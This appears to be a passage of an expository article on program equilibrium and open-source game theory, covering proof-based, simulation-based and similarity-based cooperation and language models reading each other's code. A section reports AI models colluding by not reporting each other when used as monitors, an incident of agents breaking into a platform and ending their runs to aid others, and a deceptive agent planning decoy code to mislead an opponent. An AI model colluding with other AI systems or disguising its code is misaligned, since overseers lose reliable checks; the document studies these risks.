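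Changing the rule can also make the proofs shorter. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses a lemma by James Payor and reports proofs roughly three times as efficient, judged by their length and complexity. A group of programs is called trustworthy if a proof that they all cooperate would lead them all to cooperate. Under the new rule, each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the group is trustworthy. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* gives the argument in everyday words, and no sentence in it has to refer to itself. If there is a proof that the group cooperates, there is also a proof that it is trustworthy, so the group cooperates. This reasoning proves that the group meets the definition of trustworthy, so the group cooperates.

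### Outcomes that most people guess wrong

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do against each other. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the searches would run out without finding a proof and both programs would defect. They usually reasoned that each program would need a proof about a proof about a proof, without end.

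The same guess fails for a program with the opposite default. CupodBot, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", defects only if it finds a proof that its counterpart will defect, so it never exploits a program that cooperates. Two CupodBots with a large enough limit defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than FairBot. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and they find it. A CupodBot with a very small limit is also easy to exploit. No proof fits into 10 characters, so with that limit it cooperates even with DefectBot.

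Specialists also make mistakes about such programs. Critch and colleagues describe a program, DIMCID, that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my counterpart will defect". They ask what it does against CooperateBot as an easy exercise, and answer that both cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that this answer is wrong and that, with a large enough limit, DIMCID defects against every program. Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if I cooperate, my counterpart will defect" is also provable, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. DIMCID would find that proof and defect. So if its defection is provable, DIMCID defects. By Löb's theorem, when this kind of conditional can itself be proved, so can its conclusion, which here is that DIMCID defects,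 whatever the counterpart does.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not settle the question. An argument from symmetry supports the conjecture but is incomplete. Each program is the other with the words "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, so they should choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one that defects. This argument assumes that the proof system treats the two words alike, which it might not. For example, a statement about cooperating might have a proof of 1,000 characters when the matching statement about defecting needs 1,001.

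Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a proof system in which this can't happen. Their system, $S$, is PA with two extra symbols, $c_C$ for cooperate and $c_D$ for defect, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Because the axiom is symmetric in the two symbols, swapping them throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The symmetry argument then works, so at every limit $k$, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The result is for $S$; a proof system without this symmetry would need a separate argument.

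With a shared, large enough limit, the payoffs are:

| | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |
| **CupodBot** | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

A player choosing between these two programs gets 3 more by submitting DupocBot, whichever one the other player submits. Cooperating by default with an unknown counterpart is a poor policy for programs that read each other's code.

### What a computer has checked

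Because intuition is unreliable here, Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. The work on $S$ took about two months and runs to about 159,000 lines. Language-model agents wrote most of those lines, which doesn't weaken the results because the checker accepts only valid steps.

The bounded version of Löb's theorem needs a proof system that can confirm its own proofs without too much extra length. Critch and colleagues assumed that the extra length grows in proportion to the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues use about 96,000 of the lines to prove a much looser limit for $S$, where a polynomial of degree 16 bounds the extra length, and they show that this limit is enough. Two DupocBots therefore cooperate in $S$ without any unproved assumption, although nobody has yet calculated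 the threshold for $k$.

The trusted base still includes Lean's core program, an existing library of formal logic, and ten definitions that specify things like what a program is and how to measure a proof. If one of those definitions were wrong, Lean would still check the proofs correctly, but the theorems would be about the wrong thing.

Duclaux and colleagues studied all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against itself, and determined the outcomes of 69. They proved what the programs would do because running the searches would take far too long.

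### When a search has to fail

The outcomes of the other nine pairings depend on an open question about the length of proofs. In each, one program cooperates or defects because its search found nothing, and the other program needs a short proof that the search fails.

Such a proof can be longer than the limit allows. For example, a program could search for a proof, of at most $k$ characters, that it defects against itself, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So it defects, but no proof of at most $k$ characters shows that it does.

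One of the nine unsettled pairings is DupocBot against CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except CupodBot. CupodTrollBot first searches for a proof that its counterpart is CupodBot. Against DupocBot this search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove within $k$ characters that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, which requires proving that CupodTrollBot's search, with the same limit, fails. If that proof fits, both cooperate; otherwise DupocBot defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates.

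Whether the proof fits is related to an open question about consistency. For any particular number $n$, $S$ can prove that no proof in $S$ of at most $n$ characters reaches a contradiction, if only by checking every possibility. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that proving this takes at least $n^{\varepsilon}$ characters for some $\varepsilon$ greater than 0. Nobody knows whether about $n$ characters are enough. They would be if DupocBot could find the proof it needs in any of these unsettled matches.

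PrudentBot has the same problem. Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their theorems would also hold for versions with limited proof length, given the right parameters. Critch and colleagues were less sure. Duclaux and colleagues built a PrudentBot that uses the same limit for both of its searches. It correctly defects against CooperateBot, but whether it cooperates with a copy of itself or with DupocBot depends on the open question. The idealized PrudentBot avoids this problem by using stronger axioms. A program with a length limit can only be given a higher limit, which also lengthens the search that it must prove will fail.

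### Counterparts that nobody can prove anything about

DupocBot also refuses to cooperate with a program that always cooperates if the program is so badly organized that no proof of its cooperation fits within the limit. Critch and colleagues call this "spaghetti code" and see an advantage in refusing to cooperate with it, because programmers then have a reason to write programs that others can verify.

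That incentive does little for the family if the agency's agent runs on a large language model, because there is no way yet to prove that a model with billions of weights will cooperate, even with a given probability. A proof could allow for the randomness in a model's answers. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that looks for a proof that its counterpart cooperates with probability at least $q$ and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability $q$ itself. Two copies with a large enough limit both cooperate with probability at least $2q-1$, or 90% if $q$ is 0.95. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their small programs and large neural networks, and hope that research into models' internal workings will help to close it. Until such proofs are possible, a FairBot acting for the family would defect against the agency whether or not the agency was honest.

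FairBot also depends on reading the program that will actually run. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most obviously artificial part of their setup. Suppose the agency publishes the source code of a FairBot but runs DefectBot. The family's FairBot finds a valid proof that the published program cooperates, so it cooperates too and gets 0.

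## Predicting the other program by simulation or from partial information

A program that can't prove anything about its counterpart may still be able to run it. This takes no insight into how the counterpart works, so in principle it suits a large neural network as well as a ten-line script. The simplest program of this kind has one rule:

> Run the counterpart on this program's text, and do whatever it does.

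This program cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, but it never finishes against a copy of itself. The family's program simulates the agency's program, which simulates the family's program, and so on, and no simulation can return an answer until the one inside it does. Two FairBots face a similar circularity, but they avoid the endless loop because one finite proof establishes what both will do, while a simulation has to carry out every step.

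### Cooperating outright with a small probability

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repaired the loop by adding a biased coin:

> With probability $\varepsilon$, cooperate. Otherwise, run the counterpart on this program's text and do whatever it does.

When two copies of this ε-grounded FairBot meet, each run has a chance $\varepsilon$ of ending the chain, so the chain is certain to end. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run copies the answer of the run it started, so both players always cooperate and get 3 each. The chain takes $1/\varepsilon$ runs on average, counting the first. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average is ten runs, and about one chain in 200 needs more than 50.

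The price of the coin is that the program sometimes cooperates with a defector, so it isn't quite unexploitable. Suppose the counterpart cooperates with probability $c$. The ε-grounded program then cooperates with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)c$, and the counterpart earns

$$1 + 3\big[\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)c\big] - c = 1 + 3\varepsilon + (2 - 3\varepsilon)\,c.$$

A pure defector ($c = 0$) earns $1 + 3\varepsilon$, or 1.3 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, while a cooperator earns 3. Cooperating remains a best response as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most 2/3. This is the same 1/3 condition as before, because the program always cooperates with a cooperator but cooperates with a defector only a share $\varepsilon$ of the time, and the gap between those rates, $1-\varepsilon$, must be at least 1/3.

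A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces what a defector can gain but makes the chain longer. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a defector earns only 1.03, but the chain averages 100 runs. Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, objects that the repeated runs look wasteful. Oesterheld agrees, and suggests a compiler that recognizes the pattern, draws the chain's length at random and skips the runs.

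The calculation assumes that the counterpart acts the same way in a simulation as in the real match. In a program game it has to, because it reads the same text in both and has no other information. A commercial agent with a clock, a memory or an internet connection might detect the simulation, cooperate in it and then defect in the real match. The family would also need a working copy of the agency's agent, including the model's weights, which the agency is unlikely to hand over.

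Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The coin corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to looking at the previous round. Any other strategy that reacts only to the last move can become a program in the same way, and that program is exactly as exploitable as the original strategy.

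Like tit for tat, the program cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3 when it could have had 4. Filan finds this sad, but Oesterheld is less sure, because a clever opponent may have submitted CooperateBot on purpose. Such an opponent could pick at random from a list of programs that begins with CooperateBot. The second program cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. Anyone who exploits CooperateBot then loses against the second program. This reason to cooperate depends on who wrote the counterpart. It doesn't apply to a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, because nobody is using the rock to test other programs. Oesterheld also guesses that around 30% of the entries in a real tournament don't work, and he would mostly try to defect against those.

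### Mixing simulation and proof

The family's programmer might choose simulation while the agency's programmer chooses proofs. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld showed that the two kinds of program cooperate. Take FairBot against the ε-grounded program, and let $E$ be "the ε-grounded program cooperates with FairBot":

1. If there is a proof of $E$, FairBot cooperates. This is FairBot's rule.
2. If FairBot cooperates, $E$ is true. Either the coin makes the ε-grounded program cooperate outright, or the program copies FairBot's cooperation.
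3. So if there is a proof of $E$, then $E$ is true. By Löb's theorem, $E$ has a proof.

FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, and therefore so does the ε-grounded program.

The argument is even shorter for CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation"), a program by Critch and colleagues that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". When the other program is the ε-grounded program, this follows directly from the copying rule, without Löb's theorem.

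PrudentBot's condition for cooperating is harder to meet because it requires a proof that the other program defects against DefectBot, which the ε-grounded program does only with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Oesterheld therefore relaxed the condition to defection with probability at least $\theta$. The relaxed PrudentBot cooperates with the ε-grounded program if $\theta$ is at most $1-\varepsilon$ and defects otherwise. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, a PrudentBot with $\theta = 0.9$ cooperates. One with $\theta = 0.95$ defects and gets 1.3, while the ε-grounded program gets 0.9. The programmer who picks $\varepsilon$ usually won't know the other side's $\theta$, which is another reason to keep $\varepsilon$ small.

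The full theorem covers FairBot, CIMCIC, the relaxed PrudentBot and the ε-grounded program. If $\varepsilon$ is above 0 and at most 2/3, and $\theta$ is at most $1-\varepsilon$, any two of them cooperate and form a program equilibrium. CliqueBot defects against all four. However, the theorem doesn't account for limits on proof length. Simulation doesn't avoid the proof search either, because the ε-grounded program must run FairBot's entire search before it can copy FairBot's answer.

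### Three or more players

With three players, each program has two others to simulate, and the coin may no longer stop the process. Each run starts $2(1-\varepsilon)$ new runs on average, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a program acts without simulating the others. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that average is 1.8, so the tenth level has about 357 runs on average. The process is certain to end only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 1/2, which means the programs act without simulating the others at least half the time.

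Simulating just one of the other players, chosen at random, works in some games. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe a game where this fails. Player 1 can punish either player 2 or player 3 for defecting. If player 1 sees only that player 2 defects in a simulation, it can't tell whether player 2 defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3.

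Their solution is to make all the simulations stop together. Each program takes its randomness from a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, which it receives as an input. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, suppose the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The program looks for the first number below 0.1, which is the third, so it simulates two earlier rounds:

- It runs every player's program, including its own, on the list from 0.04 onward. Each program finds a number below 0.1 at once and acts without simulating anybody.
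- It runs all of them again on the list from 0.35 onward. Each of them simulates the round above and responds to it.
- It then responds to both rounds.

Because the program has access to every player's moves over several rounds, it can carry out strategies that the original ε-grounded program can't, such as cooperating until somebody defects and never cooperating after that. Most of the simulations are duplicates, so if their results are stored, three players need only three distinct runs for each earlier round, or 27 for nine rounds. If they aren't stored, the expected running time is infinite when $\varepsilon$ is small, even though the programs are certain to stop.

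The payoffs these programs can achieve depend on whether all players receive the same list. Cooper and colleagues prove that if they do, the programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than the threat point. This folk theorem is nearly as broad as Tennenholtz's. Players can also use the shared numbers to coordinate their random choices, for example by taking turns according to a common coin flip. Each player also has a private list, and a program that consults it could act differently in simulation and in reality. Rice's theorem rules out a general test of whether a program's answer depends on its private numbers. The programs therefore check only whether another program reads its private list, and can punish it if it does.

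Without a shared list, some of these equilibria disappear. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless they both hire lawyers, in which case all three get 9. With a shared list, the threat that both will hire lawyers keeps all three cooperating.

With private lists, pirate 1 can cheat by defecting with probability 3/4, using a number just past the point where the simulations stop. Each of the other two pirates uses a separate list and has a 3/4 chance of seeing pirate 1 defect in every simulated round. Otherwise, that pirate sees no defection and cooperates. These two lists are independent of each other and of pirate 1's actual move, so both lawyers turn up at most 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 averages at least 10.66, which is more than 10, however the other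 two respond to a defection they see.

Better simulation methods can recover some of the lost equilibria, but not all. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot achieve all the equilibria of Tennenholtz's folk theorem in every game. Exactly which equilibria they can achieve is an open question. The problem doesn't arise in games where each player's action changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount regardless of what the others do, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here.

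### Seeing only how similar the two programs are

Simulation and proof both require the other program's full code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied programs that each receive only a single number measuring how different the two programs are. A mediator trusted by both sides could calculate this number, so the family and the agency could keep their programs secret from each other.

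Their simplest example uses the same payoffs as the table above. Each player submits a threshold, and the program cooperates if the difference it observes is at most that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise, which is drawn separately for each player and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, both programs observe 1/4 plus noise. The program with threshold 1/2 cooperates with probability 1/4, and the other with probability 1/2.

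If both players choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers the threshold by a small amount $d$. That player's program now cooperates with probability $1-2d$, because its threshold is lower and the observed difference is larger. The other program cooperates with probability $1-d$, because it observes the larger difference too. The player who switched earns

$$1 + 3(1-d) - (1-2d) = 3 - d,$$

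which is less than 3, so two thresholds of 1 form an equilibrium. But so does any other matching pair between 0 and 1. Two players who both choose 1/2 cooperate only half the time, and neither gains by changing alone.

Programs that see only a single number measuring how much they differ can achieve the same equilibrium outcomes as programs that read each other's source code. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that any outcome that gives both players at least their threat points is an equilibrium under some measure of difference, even one that takes only the values 0 and 1. However, the measure in their proof is 0 only if the counterpart submitted exactly the prescribed program, so it amounts to a mediator running CliqueBot's check.

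More natural measures can rule out lopsided deals like the payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5 that CliqueBot can enforce. Suppose the measure treats both players alike, is lowest for exact copies, and gives little information about the counterpart when it is high. Then, in symmetric games where payoffs add up as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on.

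The researchers built a harder version of the game to test whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation. Two complicated mathematical functions represented cooperation and defection, and a network cooperated to the extent that its output resembled the cooperative function. Full mutual cooperation gave a payoff of −1, and full mutual defection gave −5. The researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. They then trained the two networks in turn, each to maximize its own payoff against the other.

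Of the 28 runs with the preliminary training, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. All 26 runs without it ended in roughly mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. A network gains nothing from cooperating with similar programs until its counterpart does the same, so networks trained only to maximize their own payoff rarely learn to do it. Even the successful pairs, which cooperated almost fully at first, quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. The preliminary training also teaches a network to tell copies from random networks, which is easier than detecting a capable counterpart that has learned to exploit it.

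### Programs as adjustable numbers

Todorov and colleagues found a similar obstacle in their model, where players pick numbers instead of programs. If the players choose $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, player 1 cooperates with probability

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_1 + \gamma\theta_2)}},$$

and player 2's formula has the two numbers exchanged.

A $\gamma$ above the threshold of 1/3 starts the players toward cooperation but doesn't guarantee a stable result. Suppose that the numbers must lie between −5 and 5, that both players have reached 5, and that $\gamma$ is 0.5. Both cooperate almost always and earn 3.00. If player 1 jumps to −5, its cooperation falls to about 8% while player 2's falls only to 92%, and player 1 earns 3.70. A player that changed its number only in small steps would never find this opportunity. With $\gamma = 1.5$, the same jump would leave player 1 with only 0.30. Todorov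 and colleagues give a simple test for such cases, which is to hold the other player's number at the maximum and check that a player's own payoff keeps rising as its number increases to the maximum.

They also let a small neural network turn the two numbers into a probability of cooperating. The threshold then applies to a ratio, the network's sensitivity to the other player's number divided by its sensitivity to the player's own number. When they trained the network along with the players' numbers and started the ratio at 1.5, the players reached high payoffs. When both sensitivities started at zero, the players did not reliably learn to cooperate, even though the network could represent cooperation.

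### A guess about who the counterpart is

An agent often has some evidence about its counterpart but can't identify it. For example, the agent may have asked the counterpart a few questions, or know which company made its model. Duclaux and colleagues represent this evidence as a list of possible counterparts with a probability for each. Their programs cooperate if the counterparts they would cooperate with have a total probability of at least $\alpha$, so a higher $\alpha$ makes a program more cautious. Suppose the counterpart is DupocBot with probability 0.7 and DefectBot with probability 0.3. A DupocBot with $\alpha = 0.5$ cooperates, while one with $\alpha = 0.8$ defects. The less cautious one can now be exploited, because the counterpart may turn out to be DefectBot.

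Partial information helps only if it reveals something about behavior. Duclaux and colleagues prove that it changes nothing if both players have undetectable deviations, meaning that each can always replace a program with another that looks the same to the counterpart but takes any action the player likes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is then the only outcome in which neither player randomizes over programs. In their example, if an agent can distinguish test questions from real interactions, its owner can make it behave well on the tests and defect otherwise, so the test results give the other side no reason to cooperate.

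To measure how much information is enough, Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. Each payoff was 1 less than in the table above. They began with full transparency and simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. Sometimes only DupocBot survived, but more often it shared the population with CooperateBot and a program that plays tit for tat.

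They then reduced transparency, the share of uncertainty about a counterpart's identity that the evidence removes. They tested 101 transparency levels from 0 to 1 and nine levels of caution. One version of the experiment made it hard to distinguish programs that behave alike, and another made it hard to distinguish programs with similar code.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With $\alpha = 0.8$, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, cooperation required a transparency of at least 0.14 when the evidence was about behavior and 0.07 when it was about code. Programs with $\alpha = 1$ needed full transparency to cooperate. Below these thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling.

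The exact thresholds depend on which programs are included and on the open question about proof length, which leaves two pairings among these eight programs unsettled. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that the proofs exceed the length limit. When they assumed the opposite, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

### When cooperation is collusion

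Duclaux and colleagues study cooperation between AIs largely to prevent it. Developers sometimes use one AI model to check another's work. If each model would gain by reporting the other, but both do better when neither reports than when both do, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means not reporting. Evidence that would let the family's agent trust the agency's agent could also let a dishonest agent and its inspector trust each other.

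Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that the designers of such checks should control how much the models can learn about each other. They cite as a reason for concern the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Some of those agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which looks irrational for each agent individually. Duclaux and colleagues expect greater transparency to increase collusion among large language models too, but so far they have shown the effect only in their eight small programs.

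## Language models that read each other's code and written strategies

Besides proof and simulation, an agent can use a language model to predict what its counterpart will do from the counterpart's code or a plain-language account of its strategy. This requires neither a proof system nor a working copy of the counterpart. The predictions will sometimes be wrong, but cooperation doesn't require them to be perfect.

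The payoffs determine how accurate the reader has to be. Suppose the travel agency's agent reads the family's program, cooperates if it expects cooperation and defects otherwise. If its readings are correct with probability $q$, it cooperates with a cooperator with probability $q$ and with a defector with probability $1-q$, a difference of $2q-1$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, the family does better by cooperating when this difference exceeds 1/3, which means $q$ is above 2/3.

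### Predicting cooperation from source code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how well language models predict what programs will do, using a test they call SPARC. It contains 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging 76 lines each, from a public Python library. A model is given a strategy's source code and must predict whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. They found the correct answers by running the programs.

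A model might guess the answer from a class name such as `TitForTat`, or from a comment explaining the strategy. The researchers therefore made a masked version of each program, without comments and with meaningless class names. In a second, obfuscated version, they also replaced the names of functions, variables and parameters with random strings. Both versions keep the program's logic. About 2% of the obfuscated programs still contained traces of the original name.

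| Share of correct answers | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| **GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| **Mistral Small, reasoning step by step** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| **Mistral Small, answering at once** | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Mistral Small was right less than half the time when it had to answer immediately, and nearly twice as often on the original programs when it could reason first. With step-by-step reasoning, every model except the smallest Qwen was right more than two-thirds of the time, even on obfuscated code.

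Models were less accurate on the 85 strategies that involve chance. Some of those errors may have been unavoidable, because even a perfect understanding of such a strategy isn't enough to predict with certainty how a particular run will end. For example, a program that defects with probability 10% in each round has a 35% chance of completing ten rounds without defecting.

SPARC tests only whether a program cooperates with a counterpart that always cooperates. CooperateBot and tit for tat both do, although only tit for tat gives its counterpart a reason to cooperate. To tell them apart, an agent would also have to predict how the program treats a defector.

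### Newer models and harder programs

OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025, and later models read code better. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) describe tests of code understanding in higher-level languages as nearly saturated, so they used C, where memory and arithmetic mistakes are easier to overlook. They gave 14 models 500 tasks, each with a program of at most 400 lines and a property, such as "this program always finishes". The models had to decide whether the property held without reasoning step by step.

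Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 98.3% of the cases where the property held and 92.0% of those where it didn't. If an agent could tell cooperators from defectors with the same accuracy, the gap between its rates of cooperation with the two groups would be about 0.90, far above 1/3. With the accuracy of the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which was right in 90.7% and 49.4% of the cases respectively, the gap would be only 0.40.

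The models are weak almost only at spotting violations, and they get worse as programs get longer. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 77.7% of violations in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Qwen3-32B caught 90.0% in programs of up to 25 lines but only 32.1% in those of 101 to 200. Bayer and colleagues had a language model sort the 1,069 violations that the 14 models had missed. It attributed 44% to overlooking a special case and another 27% to finding the fault but explaining it away. In one example of the latter, a program repeatedly subtracts 2 from a whole number until it reaches zero. An odd number skips past zero and wraps around to a very large value, so the program never stops. Mistral Large 3 noticed the wrapping but still concluded that the number must eventually reach zero.

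These figures are averages over programs that nobody wrote to fool a language model. The agency's programmer could choose a long program with a rare trigger, the kind models misread most often.

Names matter more when a model has to identify a program's purpose. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that models' summaries of individual functions became 9 to 12 points less accurate when the names were made meaningless, and summaries of whole classes lost even more accuracy. A model reading a counterpart's code to learn its purpose therefore relies partly on names that the counterpart's programmer chose.

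### Agents that rewrite their programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had two agents, both running on the open-weight model Kimi-K2, play a game through Python programs they wrote. The programs played ten rounds, and each could read the other's current code during play. Each agent then saw the other's program and the results, and wrote a new program. Each run had ten such stages, and there were ten runs for each pairing.

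One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a payoff of 5 instead of 4 for defecting against a cooperator. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points.

The researchers gave the agents one of three objectives:

- Selfish agents had to maximize their own score.
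- Cooperative agents had to do the same while cooperating where possible and never deceiving anyone.
- Deceptive agents could also mislead the other player through their code.

All three types generally did best against cooperative agents, but the selfish and deceptive ones exploited them only moderately. Deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. In GPT-4o's classification of the programs, cooperative agents relied mostly on countermeasures, while deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints to any extent.

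One deceptive agent in the Coin Game could exploit its opponent because it could read the opponent's code. It worked out that the opponent always chose a coin by the same simple rule, and wrote a program that simulated the rule one move ahead. It also planned to disguise the program with a decoy function that looked like an ordinary greedy strategy and a comment describing the code as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program contained neither, partly because the instructions for the coding step forbade comments, and a careful reader could find the simulation in its closing lines.

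The programs inspected each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterward, but the agents kept adapting to their opponents. From the second stage on, GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous one. Between stages, the models read the opponent's previous program and wrote new programs that responded mainly to observed moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler and ended up as variants of tit for tat. The family may hire the agency only once, so it would have no earlier stages to learn from.

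In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar ones, writing each program independently. Over ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. It isn't clear how much of this came from comparing code, because the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat. One suggested way to compare programs was to count the words "DEFECT" and "COOPERATE", which is similar to the keyword search used by the last-placed entrant in the 2013 tournament.

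To see which objective would spread if successful agents were copied more often, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the standard equation for such populations:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\big[(Ax)_i - x^{\mathsf{T}}Ax\big].$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of type $i$, and $A$ is the table of average payoffs between types. The first term in the brackets is the type's average payoff in the current population, and the second is the average payoff across the whole population. A type's share grows when its payoff is above that average.

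In the Coin Game, the selfish type took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. Reading everyone's code was therefore not enough to eliminate deception. By contrast, full transparency always led to cooperation among the eight fixed programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied. However, all three types were the same model with different instructions, and a stronger reader might have exposed the deceptive ones.

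### Writing a program in response to another

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) independently arrived at a similar idea in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. They started from the problem that one neural network can't easily read another's weights, because there may be billions of them and because rearranging a network's internal units changes the weights without changing what the network does. Source code is far shorter, and language models have been trained on a great deal of it.

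In this method, two agents take turns updating their programs. On each turn, the language model o4-mini reads the other agent's program, which stays fixed, and writes a program to play with it. The model then receives the results of some trial games, along with any error messages, and revises its program several times before the other agent's turn. The finished program doesn't read its counterpart, because the model already did so while writing it. If the counterpart changes afterward, the program may no longer suit it.

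Lin and colleagues tried this on three games in which both players receive the same payoff and the difficulty is choosing matching actions. In the hardest game, the best combination gives each player 11, but a mismatch can give each of them −30. The agents quickly found the best combination in all three games. They did less well at a grid-world task in which two agents must meet at a piece of food and pick it up together. Some trials came close to the best known score, but the average fluctuated and fell toward the end. The method returned the programs from the 16th step because they had scored highest.

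The players in these experiments had no reason to deceive each other. Lin and colleagues point out that exchanging code openly is easiest to justify in fully cooperative settings. Their results are evidence that a model can respond well to an honest program, but they do not show how well it would respond to the agency's program.

### Strategies in plain language

Glass argues that a practical player today would have an AI agent analyze the other program and summarize its strategy, then act on the summary. The program itself adds little at that point, so in his Open-Strategy Dictator Game each player instead submits a short document in ordinary language, and a language model applies it.

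In the dictator game from experimental economics, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. In this version, the dictator either shares the money equally or takes all of it. The judging model receives the rules and both players' documents, and determines what the dictator's document implies for this recipient.

The amount is 60, and a player who receives $v$ gets a payoff of $\ln(1+v)$, so additional money matters less the more a player already has. Sharing gives each player $\ln 31 \approx 3.43$. Taking gives the dictator $\ln 61 \approx 4.11$ and the recipient nothing. Each pair plays twice, once in each role, and the combined payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma:

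| | Second player shares | Second player takes |
|---|---|---|
| **First player shares** | 6.87, 6.87 | 3.43, 7.55 |
| **First player takes** | 7.55, 3.43 | 4.11, 4.11 |

A dictator who shares gives up 0.68, while a recipient gains 3.43 from a share. The ratio is

$$\frac{\ln 31}{\ln 61 - \ln 31} \approx 5.07,$$

so one share received pays for about five shares given. Cooperating therefore pays if it raises the other player's chance of sharing by more than 1/5.07, or about 20 percentage points, compared with 33 in the earlier game.

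Nine documents competed, with about 500 words between them. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all 81 combinations, including each strategy against itself.

| Strategy | Shares if the recipient... | Shares given | Shares received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Mirror** | would share with Mirror | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| **2. Cooperation coalition** | cooperates, but only with other cooperators | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
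| **3. Chivalry** | would share with someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| **4. Conditional cooperator** | follows a norm of reciprocal cooperation | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
| **5. Anti-exploiter** | seems cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| **6. Universalizability** | would share with copies of itself | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| **7. Intelligence** | decides in a way that depends non-trivially on whom it faces | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
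| **8. Generous** | is anyone at all | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| **9. Selfish** | (never shares) | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

The next table lists the recipients from whom each strategy took as dictator. It shared with all the others.

| Dictator | Took from |
|---|---|
| **Generous** | nobody |
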